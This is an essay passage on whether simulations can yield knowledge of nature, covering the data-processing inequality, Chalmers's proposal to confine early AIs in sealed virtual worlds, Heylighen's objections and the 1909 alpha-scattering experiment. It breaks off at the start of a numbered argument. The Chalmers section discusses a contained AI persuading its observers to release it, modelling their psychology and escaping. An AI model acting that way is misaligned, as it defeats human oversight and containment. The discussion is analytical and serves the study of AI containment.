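# Can a Simulated World Replace the Real One as a Source of Knowledge?

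## What is being asked, and how information gets into a simulation

A computer simulation is a computer process that imitates another process step by step. Simulations were first used in meteorology and nuclear physics, just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). Scientists now use simulations to study galaxies, epidemics, economies and the climate. Airlines train pilots in simulators, and engineers teach robots to walk in simulated rooms before trying them in real ones. Some philosophers have asked whether an intelligent mind could grow up entirely inside a simulation, and others whether we are already living in one.

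A simulation contains only what its makers put into it and what follows from that. If they left something out or got it wrong, running the program longer will not fix that. Still, people use programs to forecast tomorrow's temperature, and pilots fly better after training in simulators. How much a simulated world can teach depends on what one wants to know and who is learning.

In its narrowest sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a "simulation" is a program that works out the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. A broader sense covers the whole study, including choosing the model, coding it, interpreting the output and defending the conclusions. In 1996 the philosopher Stephan Hartmann proposed a looser definition, the imitation of one process by another. Limited to imitation by computer, his definition is the most convenient here because it covers flight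 simulators as well as weather models.

Most simulations in science have a *target*, the real system that people hope to learn about by running them. *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation* (Parker, 2020) mentions targets that include the earth's climate and a set of twentieth-century financial crises. A *virtual world* is a simulation that an agent perceives and acts in as its surroundings. An *inhabitant* is an agent, human or artificial, whose experience comes from a virtual world. The *host world* is the world that contains the computer running the simulation. A game about dragons, for example, has a host world but no target.

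### Three questions

People often treat three questions about simulated worlds as one. The first is whether a mind can develop in a virtual world and keep improving there. The philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, thinks that designers could build in or simulate whatever body and culture a mind needs, while Heylighen (2012), in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, denies that intelligence could arise in a closed system. This question is about abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning new skills. The virtual world need not resemble anything real, since an agent could presumably become a good planner in a world where gravity pulls sideways.

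Whether people outside a simulation can learn about nature by running it is a separate question. The simulation needs no inhabitants for this; a weather model, for example, has none. *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?* (Beisbart, 2012) starts from the puzzle that scientists seem to gain knowledge of a real system without observing it. On Beisbart's account, an experiment is informative because the experimenter observes the system of interest, whereas someone who simulates a fluid observes a computer, not the fluid.

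This contrast is only approximate, because experimenters also work on stand-ins, such as a mouse for a patient or a scale model for a ship, and must then argue that the result carries over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a simulation built on the best celestial mechanics may represent the planets' orbits better than any experiment. That is true, but celestial mechanics became so good because astronomers had watched the planets for centuries, so the simulation still depends on their observations.

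The remaining question is what an inhabitant can learn about the host world, and the prospects look poor. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, points out that hardly anything in a working computer's behaviour depends on what its parts are made of. Speed is the exception, since a very fast machine cannot be built from slow components. But an inhabitant with only simulated clocks could not measure the computer's speed, because those clocks slow down along with everything else in the simulation.

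An AI could become very intelligent in a simulation without learning science that holds outside it. For example, an inhabitant of a virtual world with invented laws could become a brilliant physicist of that world, but its discoveries would be about a program and might not hold anywhere else. Whether an AI could do our science for us in a simulation therefore also depends on what the designers put into it.

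### The route from nature to experience

Information about nature reaches an inhabitant of a simulation through the simulation's designers. They learn some facts about nature by measuring, reading, or just living in the world, and they write some of what they know into a program. The running program then produces the sights and sounds (or, for an artificial agent, the streams of numbers) that make up the inhabitant's experience.

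Beisbart works through an example small enough to see whole. A piece of gum hangs from a ceiling on a thread, and somebody keeps pushing it. The model treats the gum as a pendulum whose angle φ obeys

φ″ = −(g/l) sin φ − (γ/m) φ′ + (f₀/ml) cos ωt

Here φ′ is the angular velocity and φ″ is the rate at which that velocity changes. Gravity is g, the length of the thread is l, the mass of the gum is m, and friction is γ, while f₀ and ω are the strength and frequency of the pushing. For some values nobody can solve this equation with pencil and paper, so the computer moves forward in small steps of time Δt. At each step, the new angle is the old angle plus Δt times the old velocity, and the new velocity is the old velocity plus Δt times the right-hand side of the equation.

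All the information this program has about the real gum comes from the starting angle, the starting velocity, the six constants, and the form of the equation. The program leaves out the draught from the window and any stretching of the thread. If the designer of a virtual room with this gum set the friction too low, the swings would be wrong, and an inhabitant could time them for years without finding the right friction value, because it is nowhere in the room.

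"What the designers know" here covers everything that went into the program, whether or not anybody had it in mind. For example, a designer might load a laser scan of a street into a virtual world without looking at it closely, and an inhabitant might then find a crack in a wall that no designer had noticed. The crack is information about a real street, and it came in with the scan.

### The data-processing inequality

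A theorem of information theory makes this point precise. Here X is the fact about nature, Y is what the designers put into the program, and Z is the inhabitant's experience. The three form a *Markov chain*, written X→Y→Z, when X can affect Z only through Y. *4F5*, a Cambridge engineering handout (Venkataramanan, 2015), defines this to mean that the probabilities for Z given both X and Y depend only on Y. In a typical engineering case, X is a message, Y is the noisy signal that arrives at the receiver, and Z is the receiver's estimate of the message, computed from Y alone.

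The theorem concerns *mutual information*, I(X;Y), which is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X before learning Y and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. The usual unit is the bit, which is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If learning Y does not change the probability of any value of X, the mutual information is zero.

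The *data-processing inequality* is then:

if X→Y→Z, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The experience can carry no more information about nature than the designers put in. Xie states the general result in lecture slides for a course at Duke University: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." The proof counts the information about X in Y and Z together in two ways. It equals what Y gives plus what Z adds once Y is known, and it also equals what Z gives plus what Y adds once Z is known. In a Markov chain, Z adds nothing once Y is known, so I(X;Y) equals I(X;Z) plus what Y adds once Z is known. That addition is never negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). The two are equal only if Z keeps all the information Y has about X.

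A faster computer, a longer run or the use of random numbers would not change this limit. A more intelligent inhabitant would not change it either, because the inhabitant's thinking is another stage of processing.

### A coin that the programmer never tossed

Suppose a real coin is bent and lands heads 70% of the time. A programmer who has never tossed it makes a virtual copy and, having no reason to favour either side, sets the chance of heads to 50%. An inhabitant of the simulation tosses the virtual coin a million times. About 50% of the tosses come up heads, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000,000) = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points.

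That is a very precise estimate of a number in the program. The real coin's 70% lies 400 standard errors away. The million tosses carry no information about the real coin, because the programmer would have typed 50% for any coin. X and Y are therefore independent, so I(X;Y) is zero, and I(X;Z) must be too.

If the programmer had typed 70% as a guess and happened to be right, the virtual coin would behave just like the real one, but its tosses would carry no information about the real coin because the guess did not depend on it. The inequality limits only information, so a simulation can still be accurate by chance. An inhabitant might hold true beliefs about the host world in the same way, but would have no way to tell them from false ones.

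Suppose the programmer first tosses the real coin 20 times and codes the share of heads into the program. If 14 tosses land heads, the program gets 70%. With this coin, the probability of exactly 14 heads is about 19%. Twelve or sixteen heads would have been unremarkable, and the virtual coin would then have settled just as firmly on 60% or 80%. The estimate from 20 real tosses has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A million virtual tosses give a standard error of about 0.05 points, but this measures only how precisely the inhabitant has estimated the programmer's number.

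If every bias from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, 20 real tosses carry on average about 1.7 bits of information about the coin's bias, and a million real tosses would carry about 9.4. A million virtual tosses from a program based on the 20 real ones carry at most 1.7.

### What the theorem leaves open

Simulations can still be useful for learning. Simon grants that a simulation is no better than the assumptions in it, but argues that it can tell us something new because people with correct assumptions may still find it very hard to discover what those assumptions imply. Correct reasoning may all be tautology, in Simon's phrase, but "only God can make direct use of that fact." *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) observes that standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Mutual information therefore takes no account of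 the work needed to derive those implications.

Whether a simulation provides new knowledge also depends on who uses it. Parker accepts that a simulation model provides no information about the world beyond what is implicit in its assumptions. A man who knows his height (1.8 metres), his weight (75.5 kilograms) and the formula for body mass index can work out that his index is 23.3. He learns nothing genuinely new in Parker's sense, though he may not have known the number before. A woman who reads a reliable forecast of 22 °C does learn something new, because other people made the measurements behind it. The inequality holds in both cases, but in the second, the program passes information about the atmosphere from people who had it to someone who did not.

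Philosophers disagree about how far such learning resembles an experiment. Mary Morgan argued in 2005 that simulations cannot surprise us in the way experiments can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Emily Parke replied that simulations often surprise the people who run them, because they cannot foresee everything their code implies and did not always write all of it. Parke is surely right, but an experiment can also surprise us by showing that our assumptions were false, and the coin programmer could run the virtual coin forever without discovering that.

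Real data can also enter a simulation later. The inequality then applies to everything that has gone in so far. Only a *closed system*, which receives no further input once it has started, is limited to its initial information. Weather forecasters start their models from recent observations. *Validation*, which means checking a simulation against observations of its target, can also bring in new information. If a programmer compares the virtual coin with 200 new tosses of the real one and corrects the code, this adds information from those tosses. But scientists often turn to simulation where such observations are scarce.

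Finally, a person in a headset can also draw on their real body, with its weight and sense of balance, and on memories of life outside the program. Someone who tossed the real bent coin many times last week will probably suspect the virtual one within a few dozen tosses. Information about nature has reached that person by two routes, and the chain X→Y→Z describes only one of them. An AI that had read human books before it entered the virtual world would be in a similar position, unlike an AI that had only known the virtual world.

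A simulation can contain a lot of one kind of information and none of another, so each of the eight cases below is about just one kind.

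## An AI raised in a sealed virtual world: Chalmers and Heylighen

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human would also be better than humans at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself, which could design a better one, and so on, a process called an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers took this idea seriously, and in 2010 he asked how people could examine such machines before giving them power over the real world. He proposed creating the first ones in virtual worlds. An AI could act freely there, and even design its own successors, while people watched from outside and decided whether to release it.

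Nothing must leak out of such a world. Its simulated laws must give the inhabitants no way to affect the host world or escape into it, as the red pill lets people do in the film *The Matrix*. But Chalmers saw that the human observers were a weaker safeguard than the simulated laws. A very intelligent AI that could talk to them might promise to cure diseases or end poverty if they let it out. If it had read human books, it could work out how its observers think and behave in whatever way would persuade them to release it. So the designers must also stop information from leaking in, and one of the maxims Chalmers draws up for them is "Minimize input".

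That maxim turns a safety proposal into a test case for the theory of knowledge. The designers of a well-sealed world try to give the AI inside no information about the host world, so it has almost none. By the data-processing inequality, the AI could learn nothing about nature beyond what they accidentally reveal.

Chalmers calls a perfect seal "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI that nobody observes is useless, and observing it lets information out. Some information also gets in, because people designed the world and the AI might infer something about them from the design. He thinks a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world would almost certainly escape, but that keeping early systems in one would still be safer than giving them robot bodies. If the seal did hold, how intelligent could the AI become, and what could it know?

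However well the AI redesigns itself, it cannot have more speed or memory than its host computer, and a detailed simulation of a physical world would use up much of both. A less demanding design gives the world a simple physics and runs the minds as separate programs alongside it, as many virtual worlds already do. The inhabitants might well become dualists, because they would find no brains in their heads. They also could not study or improve their own minds unless the designers gave them special access. Chalmers therefore expects any intelligence explosion in a virtual world to be limited, at least while computing power is scarce. He finds this acceptable because it would give people time to examine the situation.

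### Heylighen's reply

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited responses to the proposal and printed them in two special issues. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, summarises the first batch, which included *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* by the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen. The title refers to a philosophical thought experiment in which a computer feeds false experiences to a brain kept alive in a tank. Heylighen thinks a sealed AI would be in the same position and would never become intelligent enough for its escape to be a concern. According to Awret, he holds that confining an AI to a virtual environment would greatly diminish its capacity.

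Chalmers counted 26 contributions and put Heylighen among seven wholehearted sceptics. He complained that Heylighen had expressed doubts without really engaging with the premises of the argument for an intelligence explosion. The complaint is partly fair, but Heylighen's paper contains at least four separate arguments about what a sealed mind would lack. They are best considered one at a time because some are stronger than others.

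### Does intelligence need real surroundings?

Heylighen's first argument comes from *embodied cognition*, the view that intelligence depends on continuous interaction between a body and its surroundings. He regards intelligence as the skill of adapting to a changing world. Animals acquire this skill through high-bandwidth contact with the world. A great deal of information passes through their senses and muscles every second, and each movement changes what they sense next. A program that manipulates symbols in a closed box has no comparable exchange with its surroundings.

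Heylighen's argument is better understood as a point about unplanned detail than about bandwidth, which a virtual world can supply in plenty. An ordinary high-definition screen showing 60 frames a second displays about 3 billion bits per second before compression, while a common estimate for what one human eye sends to the brain is about 10 million. However, a program of modest size may generate all the pictures on the screen, and even a very long stream of them may carry no information about nature. Unlike most simulated streets, a real one has an endless supply of things that nobody thought to put there, such as a door that sticks in wet weather.

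Some of the most famous evidence for embodied cognition comes from an experiment that the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around. Its movements pulled along a second kitten, which rode in a small carriage and saw much the same things without walking. Held and Hein then tested both on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

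In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether riding in the carriage had made the passengers timid or unresponsive. They gave the same kitten both experiences, one for each eye, by having it walk with one eye uncovered and ride with the other uncovered. On the cliff, the kitten succeeded when it used the eye that had been open while it walked and failed when it used the other, whereas general timidity would have affected its performance with both eyes.

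Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result, and some doubted that walking was what mattered. In 1988 Walk and colleagues gave some passive kittens toy racing cars to watch, while others could drive a go-cart by lifting their heads against a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, but kittens that had the same light and nothing to hold their attention did not. The kittens watching racing cars controlled only where they looked, which suggests that attention may also explain much of the carousel result.

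Both of Held and Hein's kittens were in the real world. The passenger saw real walls by real light and still failed, so being in the real world was not enough. It lacked control over its own movements, or perhaps a reason to pay attention, and a virtual world can provide both, as video games already do. Testing whether reality matters would require comparing kittens that walk through a real room with kittens that walk through an equally responsive simulated one. The carousel experiment supports the claim that learners need feedback from their own actions, which is weaker than Heylighen's claim.

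The first argument has failed as a prediction about AI. Language models learned mainly from text, without a body or an animal's continuous experience of seeing and moving, and they now prove new theorems and write complex software. Heylighen could fairly reply that the text records what people with bodies saw and did, but this shows only that somebody must have had a body at some stage, and that an AI can learn from what they recorded. According to Awret, Heylighen also holds that nobody could successfully simulate human senses, which evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years. Machines now recognise speech and faces very well without copying the ear or the eye. Robots have improved more slowly than language models, which is at least consistent with Heylighen's view.

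### Giving the AI a body

Chalmers answered in 2012 that if embodiment is crucial to intelligence, designers can provide it. They could put the AI in a robot surrounded by other intelligent systems, or simulate a body and its surroundings along with the brain. He guessed, without claiming the estimate was scientific, that researchers would be able to simulate individual brain cells very well by 2100. They would then need another century for the rest of the brain's structure and one more century for the body and environment.

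A robot in a real room is no longer in a sealed world, so only the second option rescues the 2010 proposal. In *Embodiment or Envatment?*, Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) think that keeping a living brain working normally in a vat would take far more than people imagine. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the energy the body gets from oxygen. When neurons in one region become active, the blood supply there has to increase almost at once. The brain also helps control its own supply of glucose by making the adrenal glands release hormones that raise blood sugar. A tank of nutrients with a pump could not do this, because the equipment would have to respond to the brain from moment to moment and let the brain regulate it.

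A device that stimulates the optic nerve must also shift its image exactly as the brain tries to move the eyes, without upsetting the life support. Cosmelli and Thompson argue that a vat that did all this would be a substitute body. They conclude that the brain inside it would no longer be a brain in a vat in the philosophers' sense, and that the whole arrangement would be "a body in the world".

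Much of this argument does not apply to an AI, and was not meant to, since Cosmelli and Thompson are writing about living brains and what consciousness depends on. A program has no blood supply, and a computer's electricity supply does not have to vary region by region with the program's thoughts. The part about the senses does apply, because a simulated world must also respond correctly to whatever its inhabitant does. But here they rely mainly on how hard it is to imagine a supercomputer doing the job, which is a weak reason to think that only real sense organs could do it.

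One of their own examples suggests the opposite. Researchers played sounds to infant ferrets through "virtual ears" that altered sound as a mature ferret's ears would. The results indicated that, as a ferret grows, changes in how its brain represents the location of sounds come entirely from changes in its ears and other outer structures. If so, the simulated ears successfully substituted for real adult ones. But someone first had to find out how adult ferret ears alter sound. A simulated body can replace a real one in the respects that people have measured and coded, but its designers have to guess the rest.

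Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, rejects both of Chalmers's options. He argues that no algorithm can be an embodied agent, even inside a robot. A living cell makes its own parts. The enzymes that read its genes are themselves products of those genes, and they fold into working shapes only in the chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains. A cell has no clear line between hardware and software, whereas computer engineers draw that line as sharply as they can so that the same program will run on many machines. A robot's program receives numbers from sensors that people chose and built.

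For this reason Jaeger places every algorithm in a "small world", where each problem has a defined starting point and goal and a finite set of possible steps between them. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and sometimes misleading, and they must first work out what the problem is. If he is right, an AI walking around Brussels in a robot body would be as confined to a small world as one that had never left its simulation.

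Jaeger says that nothing is hidden from an algorithm in its small world, but this seems to confuse the algorithm with the thing it is connected to. An inhabitant of a virtual city might see one street at a time and have to guess what is round the corner, so it could easily be misled. All the facts about the city are in the host computer's memory, but that does not give the inhabitant access to them. A robot with a camera in a real city is in the same position.

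Jaeger also made a testable prediction. He listed seven components of general intelligence and held that algorithms could handle only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. The other four were common sense, coping with ambiguity, setting one's own goals, and creating new ways to represent what one knows. Language models now handle vague requests and everyday common sense well enough for millions of people to rely on them. Jaeger would call this mimicry, but in 2010 Chalmers had stipulated a behavioural standard for intelligence, under which sufficiently good mimicry counts as intelligence.

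The remaining claim is about agency. An organism must keep working to stay alive, so some things matter to it, whereas people can store a program, delete it and reload it without harming its performance. Jaeger may be right that nothing matters to such a program the way food matters to a bacterium. I don't expect this to limit what the program can find out, as long as someone gives it something to look for.

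### Where would a simulated culture come from?

Heylighen's second argument is that everyone's intelligence depends partly on other people. People think with words, numbers and methods that millions of others worked out over thousands of years. A clever child who grew up alone on an island would not invent long division, let alone calculus. A sealed AI would be in the same position, however fast it could think.

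This argument has held up best. Today's AI systems became generally capable by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody has produced comparable ability by training a program in a sealed virtual world. Doing so may still be possible, since learning from human writing was so much easier that few had reason to try anything else.

Chalmers treated culture the same way as embodiment. He argued that designers could surround the AI with other intelligent systems, or simulate its cultural environment along with its physical one. This would take more computing power, but he saw no other obstacle. The difficulty is deciding what the simulated culture would contain, which he did not say.

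The designers might copy human culture into the virtual world. The AI could then draw on the knowledge of millions of people, as Heylighen requires, and it would also learn a good deal about nature, because human books are full of observations. But this would break the seal, and Chalmers warned that an AI with access to human texts could model our psychology and use it to get out. Filling the virtual world with simulated copies of real people would have the same effect, since the copies would have those people's memories.

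Inventing a culture would not avoid the problem either. A novelist who makes up a country still gives its people money, jealousy and funerals, because that is what the novelist knows. The AI would learn less about us from an invented culture than from a library, but it would also learn less overall.

The remaining possibility is to let the inhabitants develop a culture of their own. This can happen in principle, since the first human cultures had no older ones to borrow from. But human culture took a great many people to develop, and by a common estimate more than 100 billion humans have been born. Simulated inhabitants might need fewer lives if they were more intelligent or never forgot anything, but they would all have to share one host computer.

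A culture that developed inside the virtual world might greatly improve the AI's abilities. Its mathematics could be as good as ours, since a proof does not depend on which world one lives in, but its science would still be about the virtual world. The 2012 reply can therefore answer Heylighen's doubt about whether a sealed mind could become intelligent. However, that mind could learn about the real world only from a culture that came from it, and the 2010 proposal was designed to keep such a culture out.

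### Values

Heylighen's third argument concerns values. To improve, a mind must be able to tell better from worse. Humans get this ability from evolution, culture and experience of what hurts or works. Heylighen thinks a sealed AI would have none of these sources, so it would have no direction to develop in.

Chalmers found this point intriguing. He takes Heylighen to be suggesting that a lack of values, like a lack of resources, might slow an intelligence explosion until it levels off. But the only reason Heylighen gives for expecting such a lack is that values need a rich environment, so the worry disappears if the virtual world is rich enough.

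A simpler answer is that designers can give a program a goal directly, or reward it for certain behaviour, as Chalmers explained in 2010. A goal such as "find shorter proofs" takes one line to state and could keep a very intelligent system busy for a long time. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that a mind can combine any degree of intelligence with almost any values. If that is right, an AI without human values could still improve, though perhaps at something people do not care about.

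Heylighen's argument is stronger when the goal refers to the real world. Suppose designers reward a sealed AI for inventing medicines that cure simulated patients. If the designers have misunderstood the disease, the AI will get better at curing a condition that no real patient has. Its experience would never correct the goal, because the designers' mistake is part of the only world it knows.

### Must a closed system stop improving?

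Heylighen's most general argument would apply even to an AI with a body, a culture and a goal. An AI that improves itself in a closed system takes its own output as its next input, over and over. Heylighen compares this to pressing the square-root key on a calculator repeatedly. Starting from 100, one gets

100, 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, 1.15, 1.07, ...

and the numbers approach 1. The square root of 1 is 1, so nothing further happens there. Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point* of the function. In general, if f turns one generation of the AI into the next, a fixed point is a value x for which f(x) = x, and Heylighen expects closed self-improvement to end at one.

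The square root does behave like this, but many other functions do not. If each generation adds 1 to the last, or doubles it, the numbers grow forever. Even a function with a fixed point may not settle there. The function f(x) = 4x(1 − x) has a fixed point at 0.75, yet starting from 0.3 it gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09 and keeps jumping around. One example of convergence cannot show that every closed process converges. Heylighen would need a reason to think that self-improvement is more like taking square roots than adding 1.

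The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised a related objection in the same symposium. If each generation improves on the last by an exponentially smaller amount, intelligence approaches a limit. For example, gains of 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on never add up to more than 20. Chalmers replied that his argument assumes each gain is at least some fixed amount. He supports this assumption with his proportionality thesis, which holds that if one designer is more intelligent than another by some amount, the systems it can design will be more intelligent by that amount too. He admits that his argument may depend largely on this thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators examined it.

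Shrinking gains can still add up without limit. If the gains are 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, their sum grows forever, but so slowly that it takes 12,367 generations to pass 100. So even if the proportionality thesis is false, improvement might continue indefinitely, perhaps too slowly for an observer to notice.

A real computer's memory has only a finite number of possible states. If its program is deterministic (each state fixes the next), it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. Heylighen is therefore right that no sealed AI on a finite machine could improve without end. But it could run for a very long time before repeating. A memory of just 300 bits, enough for about 38 letters of text, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A simple counter that passed through a billion of them every second would need more than 10⁷³ years to start again,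 and the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. The certainty of eventual repetition therefore gives no reason to expect stagnation soon, though the calculation doesn't show that an AI would keep improving, since a counter passes through its states without learning anything.

Heylighen's other examples come from real software. One is a *compiler*, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions for a machine. A compiler that makes programs faster can also translate its own code, and the result is a faster compiler. This improves the compiler only once, because the faster version applies the same rules as before. When it translates its own code again, it produces an identical copy of itself.

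It stops because the compiler has a fixed list of rules and no way to look for new ones. A program that invented new rules, timed the results and kept whatever worked could go further without outside help, since the host computer can measure speed. That program would also reach a limit eventually, but the compiler example doesn't show where.

Artificial life is a better example for Heylighen, because its programs do search. In these simulations, small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and processor time. The best known is the biologist Thomas Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s. Ray started it with a self-copying program 80 instructions long. Parasites about half that length soon evolved and used their neighbours' code to reproduce, and other programs then evolved defences. But these simulations have tended to stop producing important novelties after an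 active early period, and none has produced anything like an animal with a brain.

This is evidence that small closed worlds stagnate, but it is weaker evidence about large ones. The earth has been nearly closed to information for most of its history, yet it produced eyes and language. Sunlight supplies energy but no instructions for building an eye, and as far as anyone knows, no outside culture taught humans to speak. If being closed were enough to cause stagnation, neither eyes nor language should exist. Artificial life more likely stagnates because its worlds are small and simple, so the programs in them soon have little left to adapt to. A designer with a large enough computer could try to fix that, although nobody knows how large it would have to be.

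Heylighen cites the psychiatrist and mathematician W. Ross Ashby, whose conclusion was more hopeful. In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) held that an isolated system with unchanging laws "will develop organisms that are adapted to their environments." Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* summarizes the core of the reasoning. Systems tend towards equilibrium, and most of their possible states are not equilibria, so a system that reaches one has in effect selected a few states and rejected the rest. Heylighen stresses that the system comes to rest and Ashby stresses what it has selected by then, so they can both be right about the same simulation. How impressive its organisms are when change slows will depend on how much they had to adapt to.

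More direct evidence comes from programs that learn games by playing against themselves and from language models trained on their own output, but the two support different conclusions. Even if a sealed AI could keep improving forever, the limit on what it could know about nature would remain.

### The Global Brain

Heylighen thinks superhuman intelligence can emerge, but only from a network of people, computers and other technologies that organises itself as its connections improve. This "Global Brain", as he calls it, would not need a simulated body or culture, because the people in it already have real ones, and they bring their values with them. Awret notes that this resembles a possibility Chalmers had considered, in which human brains become more capable because their surroundings improve and become part of the thinking.

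Developments since 2012 support part of Heylighen's argument. Today's AI systems learned from writing that people had put on the internet, and engineers improve them with human feedback and connect them to search engines and other software. They don't fit the description of an isolated machine working everything out for itself. But Heylighen's claim that superhuman intelligence could arise only in a distributed form now looks wrong. A single model running in a data centre can outperform most people, and on some problems all of them, without help while it works.

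The Global Brain has one advantage that no amount of computing power could give a sealed AI. Its members include people with telescopes, thermometers and laboratories, so it keeps receiving new information about nature, and somebody may notice if its theories are wrong.

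## Atoms in 1910: an experiment that no simulation could have replaced

A sealed AI has no laboratory. How much it loses depends on what its designers know, because they can write any law they know into its virtual world. In *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, Roush (2017) argues that when something that affects the answer is still unknown, an experiment can answer a question that no simulation built with the same knowledge could. Roush's main example is a 1909 experiment in Manchester, in which two physicists aimed fast particles at metal plates and found that a few bounced back.

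### What physicists knew about atoms

J. J. Thomson had announced the discovery of the electron in 1897. Electrons have a negative charge and very little mass, and every atom contains some. Since atoms are electrically neutral, they had to contain positive charge too, but nobody knew how it was arranged. Roush adds that nobody had measured the radius of an atom, but Baily (2012) explains in *Early Atomic Models* that physicists had estimated it at around 10⁻⁸ centimetres.

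In Thomson's best-known model, the positive charge evenly filled a sphere as large as the atom, and the electrons circled inside it in rings. He didn't take the sphere literally, but the model explained a good deal of chemistry, including why similar elements recur at intervals in the periodic table.

Thomson's model of the atom also seemed to pass an experimental test in 1910. J. A. Crowther sent beta particles, which are fast electrons, through thin sheets of metal and used Thomson's formulas to calculate how many electrons each atom contained. When he assumed that the positive charge filled the atom, he got about three electrons per unit of atomic weight for every element he tested from carbon to platinum. When he assumed that the charge came in separate points, the figure rose from 3.7 for carbon to 33.5 for platinum, which contradicted Thomson's earlier finding that it should be roughly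 constant. Crowther concluded that the positive charge was spread out, and anyone writing a simulation of an atom that year would have had good reason to assume the same.

The Manchester physicists used alpha particles, which some radioactive substances emit. An alpha particle has about 8,000 times the mass of an electron and carries two units of positive charge. Ernest Rutherford, who ran the laboratory, believed he had shown that it is a helium atom without its electrons. According to *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus* (2012), Thomson still pictured the alpha particle as a cluster of 10 to 12 electrons, while Rutherford came to treat it as a point.

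In Thomson's model, no single atom could deflect such a heavy, fast particle much, because the positive charge was spread too thinly to push hard anywhere. A particle crossing a metal foil would get thousands of tiny pushes in random directions. Most of these would cancel, so the total deflection would grow only with the square root of the number of atoms. A hundred atoms would deflect a particle about ten times as much as one atom.

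### Particles that came back

Hans Geiger was already measuring these small deflections when Rutherford suggested that Ernest Marsden, a 19-year-old student, look for alpha particles reflected from a metal surface. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Alpha Particles and the Atom*, Marsden doubted that Rutherford expected to find any.

*On a Diffuse Reflection of the α-Particles* (Geiger and Marsden, 1909) describes a simple apparatus. A glass tube of radioactive gas emitted alpha particles through a thin mica window. A lead plate blocked their direct path to a screen coated with zinc sulphide, which flashes when an alpha particle hits it. When Geiger and Marsden put a piece of metal about a centimetre from the end of the tube, flashes appeared at once, and they counted them through a microscope. Gold gave 67 a minute, silver 27 and aluminium 3.4. With no metal there, they saw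 about one a minute from particles that had bounced off the air, and they subtracted these.

They also stacked thin gold foils and found that more layers sent back more particles, up to a point, which showed that the particles were turning back inside the metal and not at its surface. To measure the share that came back, they used a platinum plate and a source whose output they could calculate, and got about 1 in 8,000. Rutherford's *The Scattering of α and β Particles by Matter* (1911) gives about 1 in 20,000 for a gold foil 0.00004 centimetres thick, though popular accounts often attach the platinum figure to gold foil.

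Both shares are small, but Thomson's model could not produce anything close to them. When deflections build up from many small pushes, the chance that the total exceeds an angle φ is

P = e^(−φ²/θ²)

where θ is the average deflection for that foil. Geiger had found that a gold foil 0.00017 centimetres thick most often turned alpha particles by 1°40′, which makes θ about 2.4°. The chance of a turn of more than 90° then comes out below 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰. Particles were coming back from a foil a quarter as thick.

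Rutherford concluded that a single atom must be turning each of these particles round, and that only a very concentrated charge could do it. Suppose a gold atom has a charge of 100 units at its centre. An alpha particle flying straight at the centre would slow down as the repulsion grew, and would stop where its energy of motion was used up. Rutherford calculated this distance, b, as 3.4 × 10⁻¹² centimetres, roughly 3,000 times smaller than the radius of the atom. If the particle's path is off-centre by a distance p, it turns through an angle φ given by

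cot(φ/2) = 2p/b

A particle therefore turns by more than 90° only if it is aimed within b/2 of the centre, and very few are. For a foil of thickness t with n atoms per cubic centimetre, the share that turns this far is (π/4)ntb². Rutherford's values for gold give about 1 in 45,000. That is a little under half the share he quoted for the foil, which is close for such a rough experiment.

### Why this did not settle the matter

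At the time, hardly anyone thought the experiment had proved that atoms have a nucleus. Rutherford's theory explained how particles scatter and almost nothing else, and it did not determine whether the central charge was positive or negative. He also showed that Crowther's results fitted the new theory as well as they fitted Thomson's, with a different constant in the formula. Niels Bohr later recalled that people did not take the model seriously.

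Wróblewski (2012), in *The Centennial of the Atomic Nucleus*, finds only a two-page summary of the discovery of the nucleus in Rutherford's 700-page book of 1913. *Textbook myths about early atomic models* (2022) counts seven pages, which is still few. At a conference on the structure of matter that year, Thomson gave a long opening talk on his own atom, and Rutherford mentioned his briefly in the discussion. The evidence that changed minds was already appearing. Geiger and Marsden published new counts in 1913 that followed Rutherford's formula as the number of particles varied from 1 to 250,000, and Bohr used the nucleus to explain the colours of light that hydrogen gives off.

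Roush's argument is about how alpha particles scatter from gold, a question that is easy to confuse with what an atom looks like inside. The experiment answered the scattering question as soon as somebody had counted the flashes, but working out the atom's structure took several more years and other kinds of evidence.

### A programmer with the knowledge of 1910

Roush imagines a programmer who has a modern computer but knows only what physicists knew at the time. The argument goes roughly like this:

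1. The question is at what angles alpha particles leave a thin gold foil.
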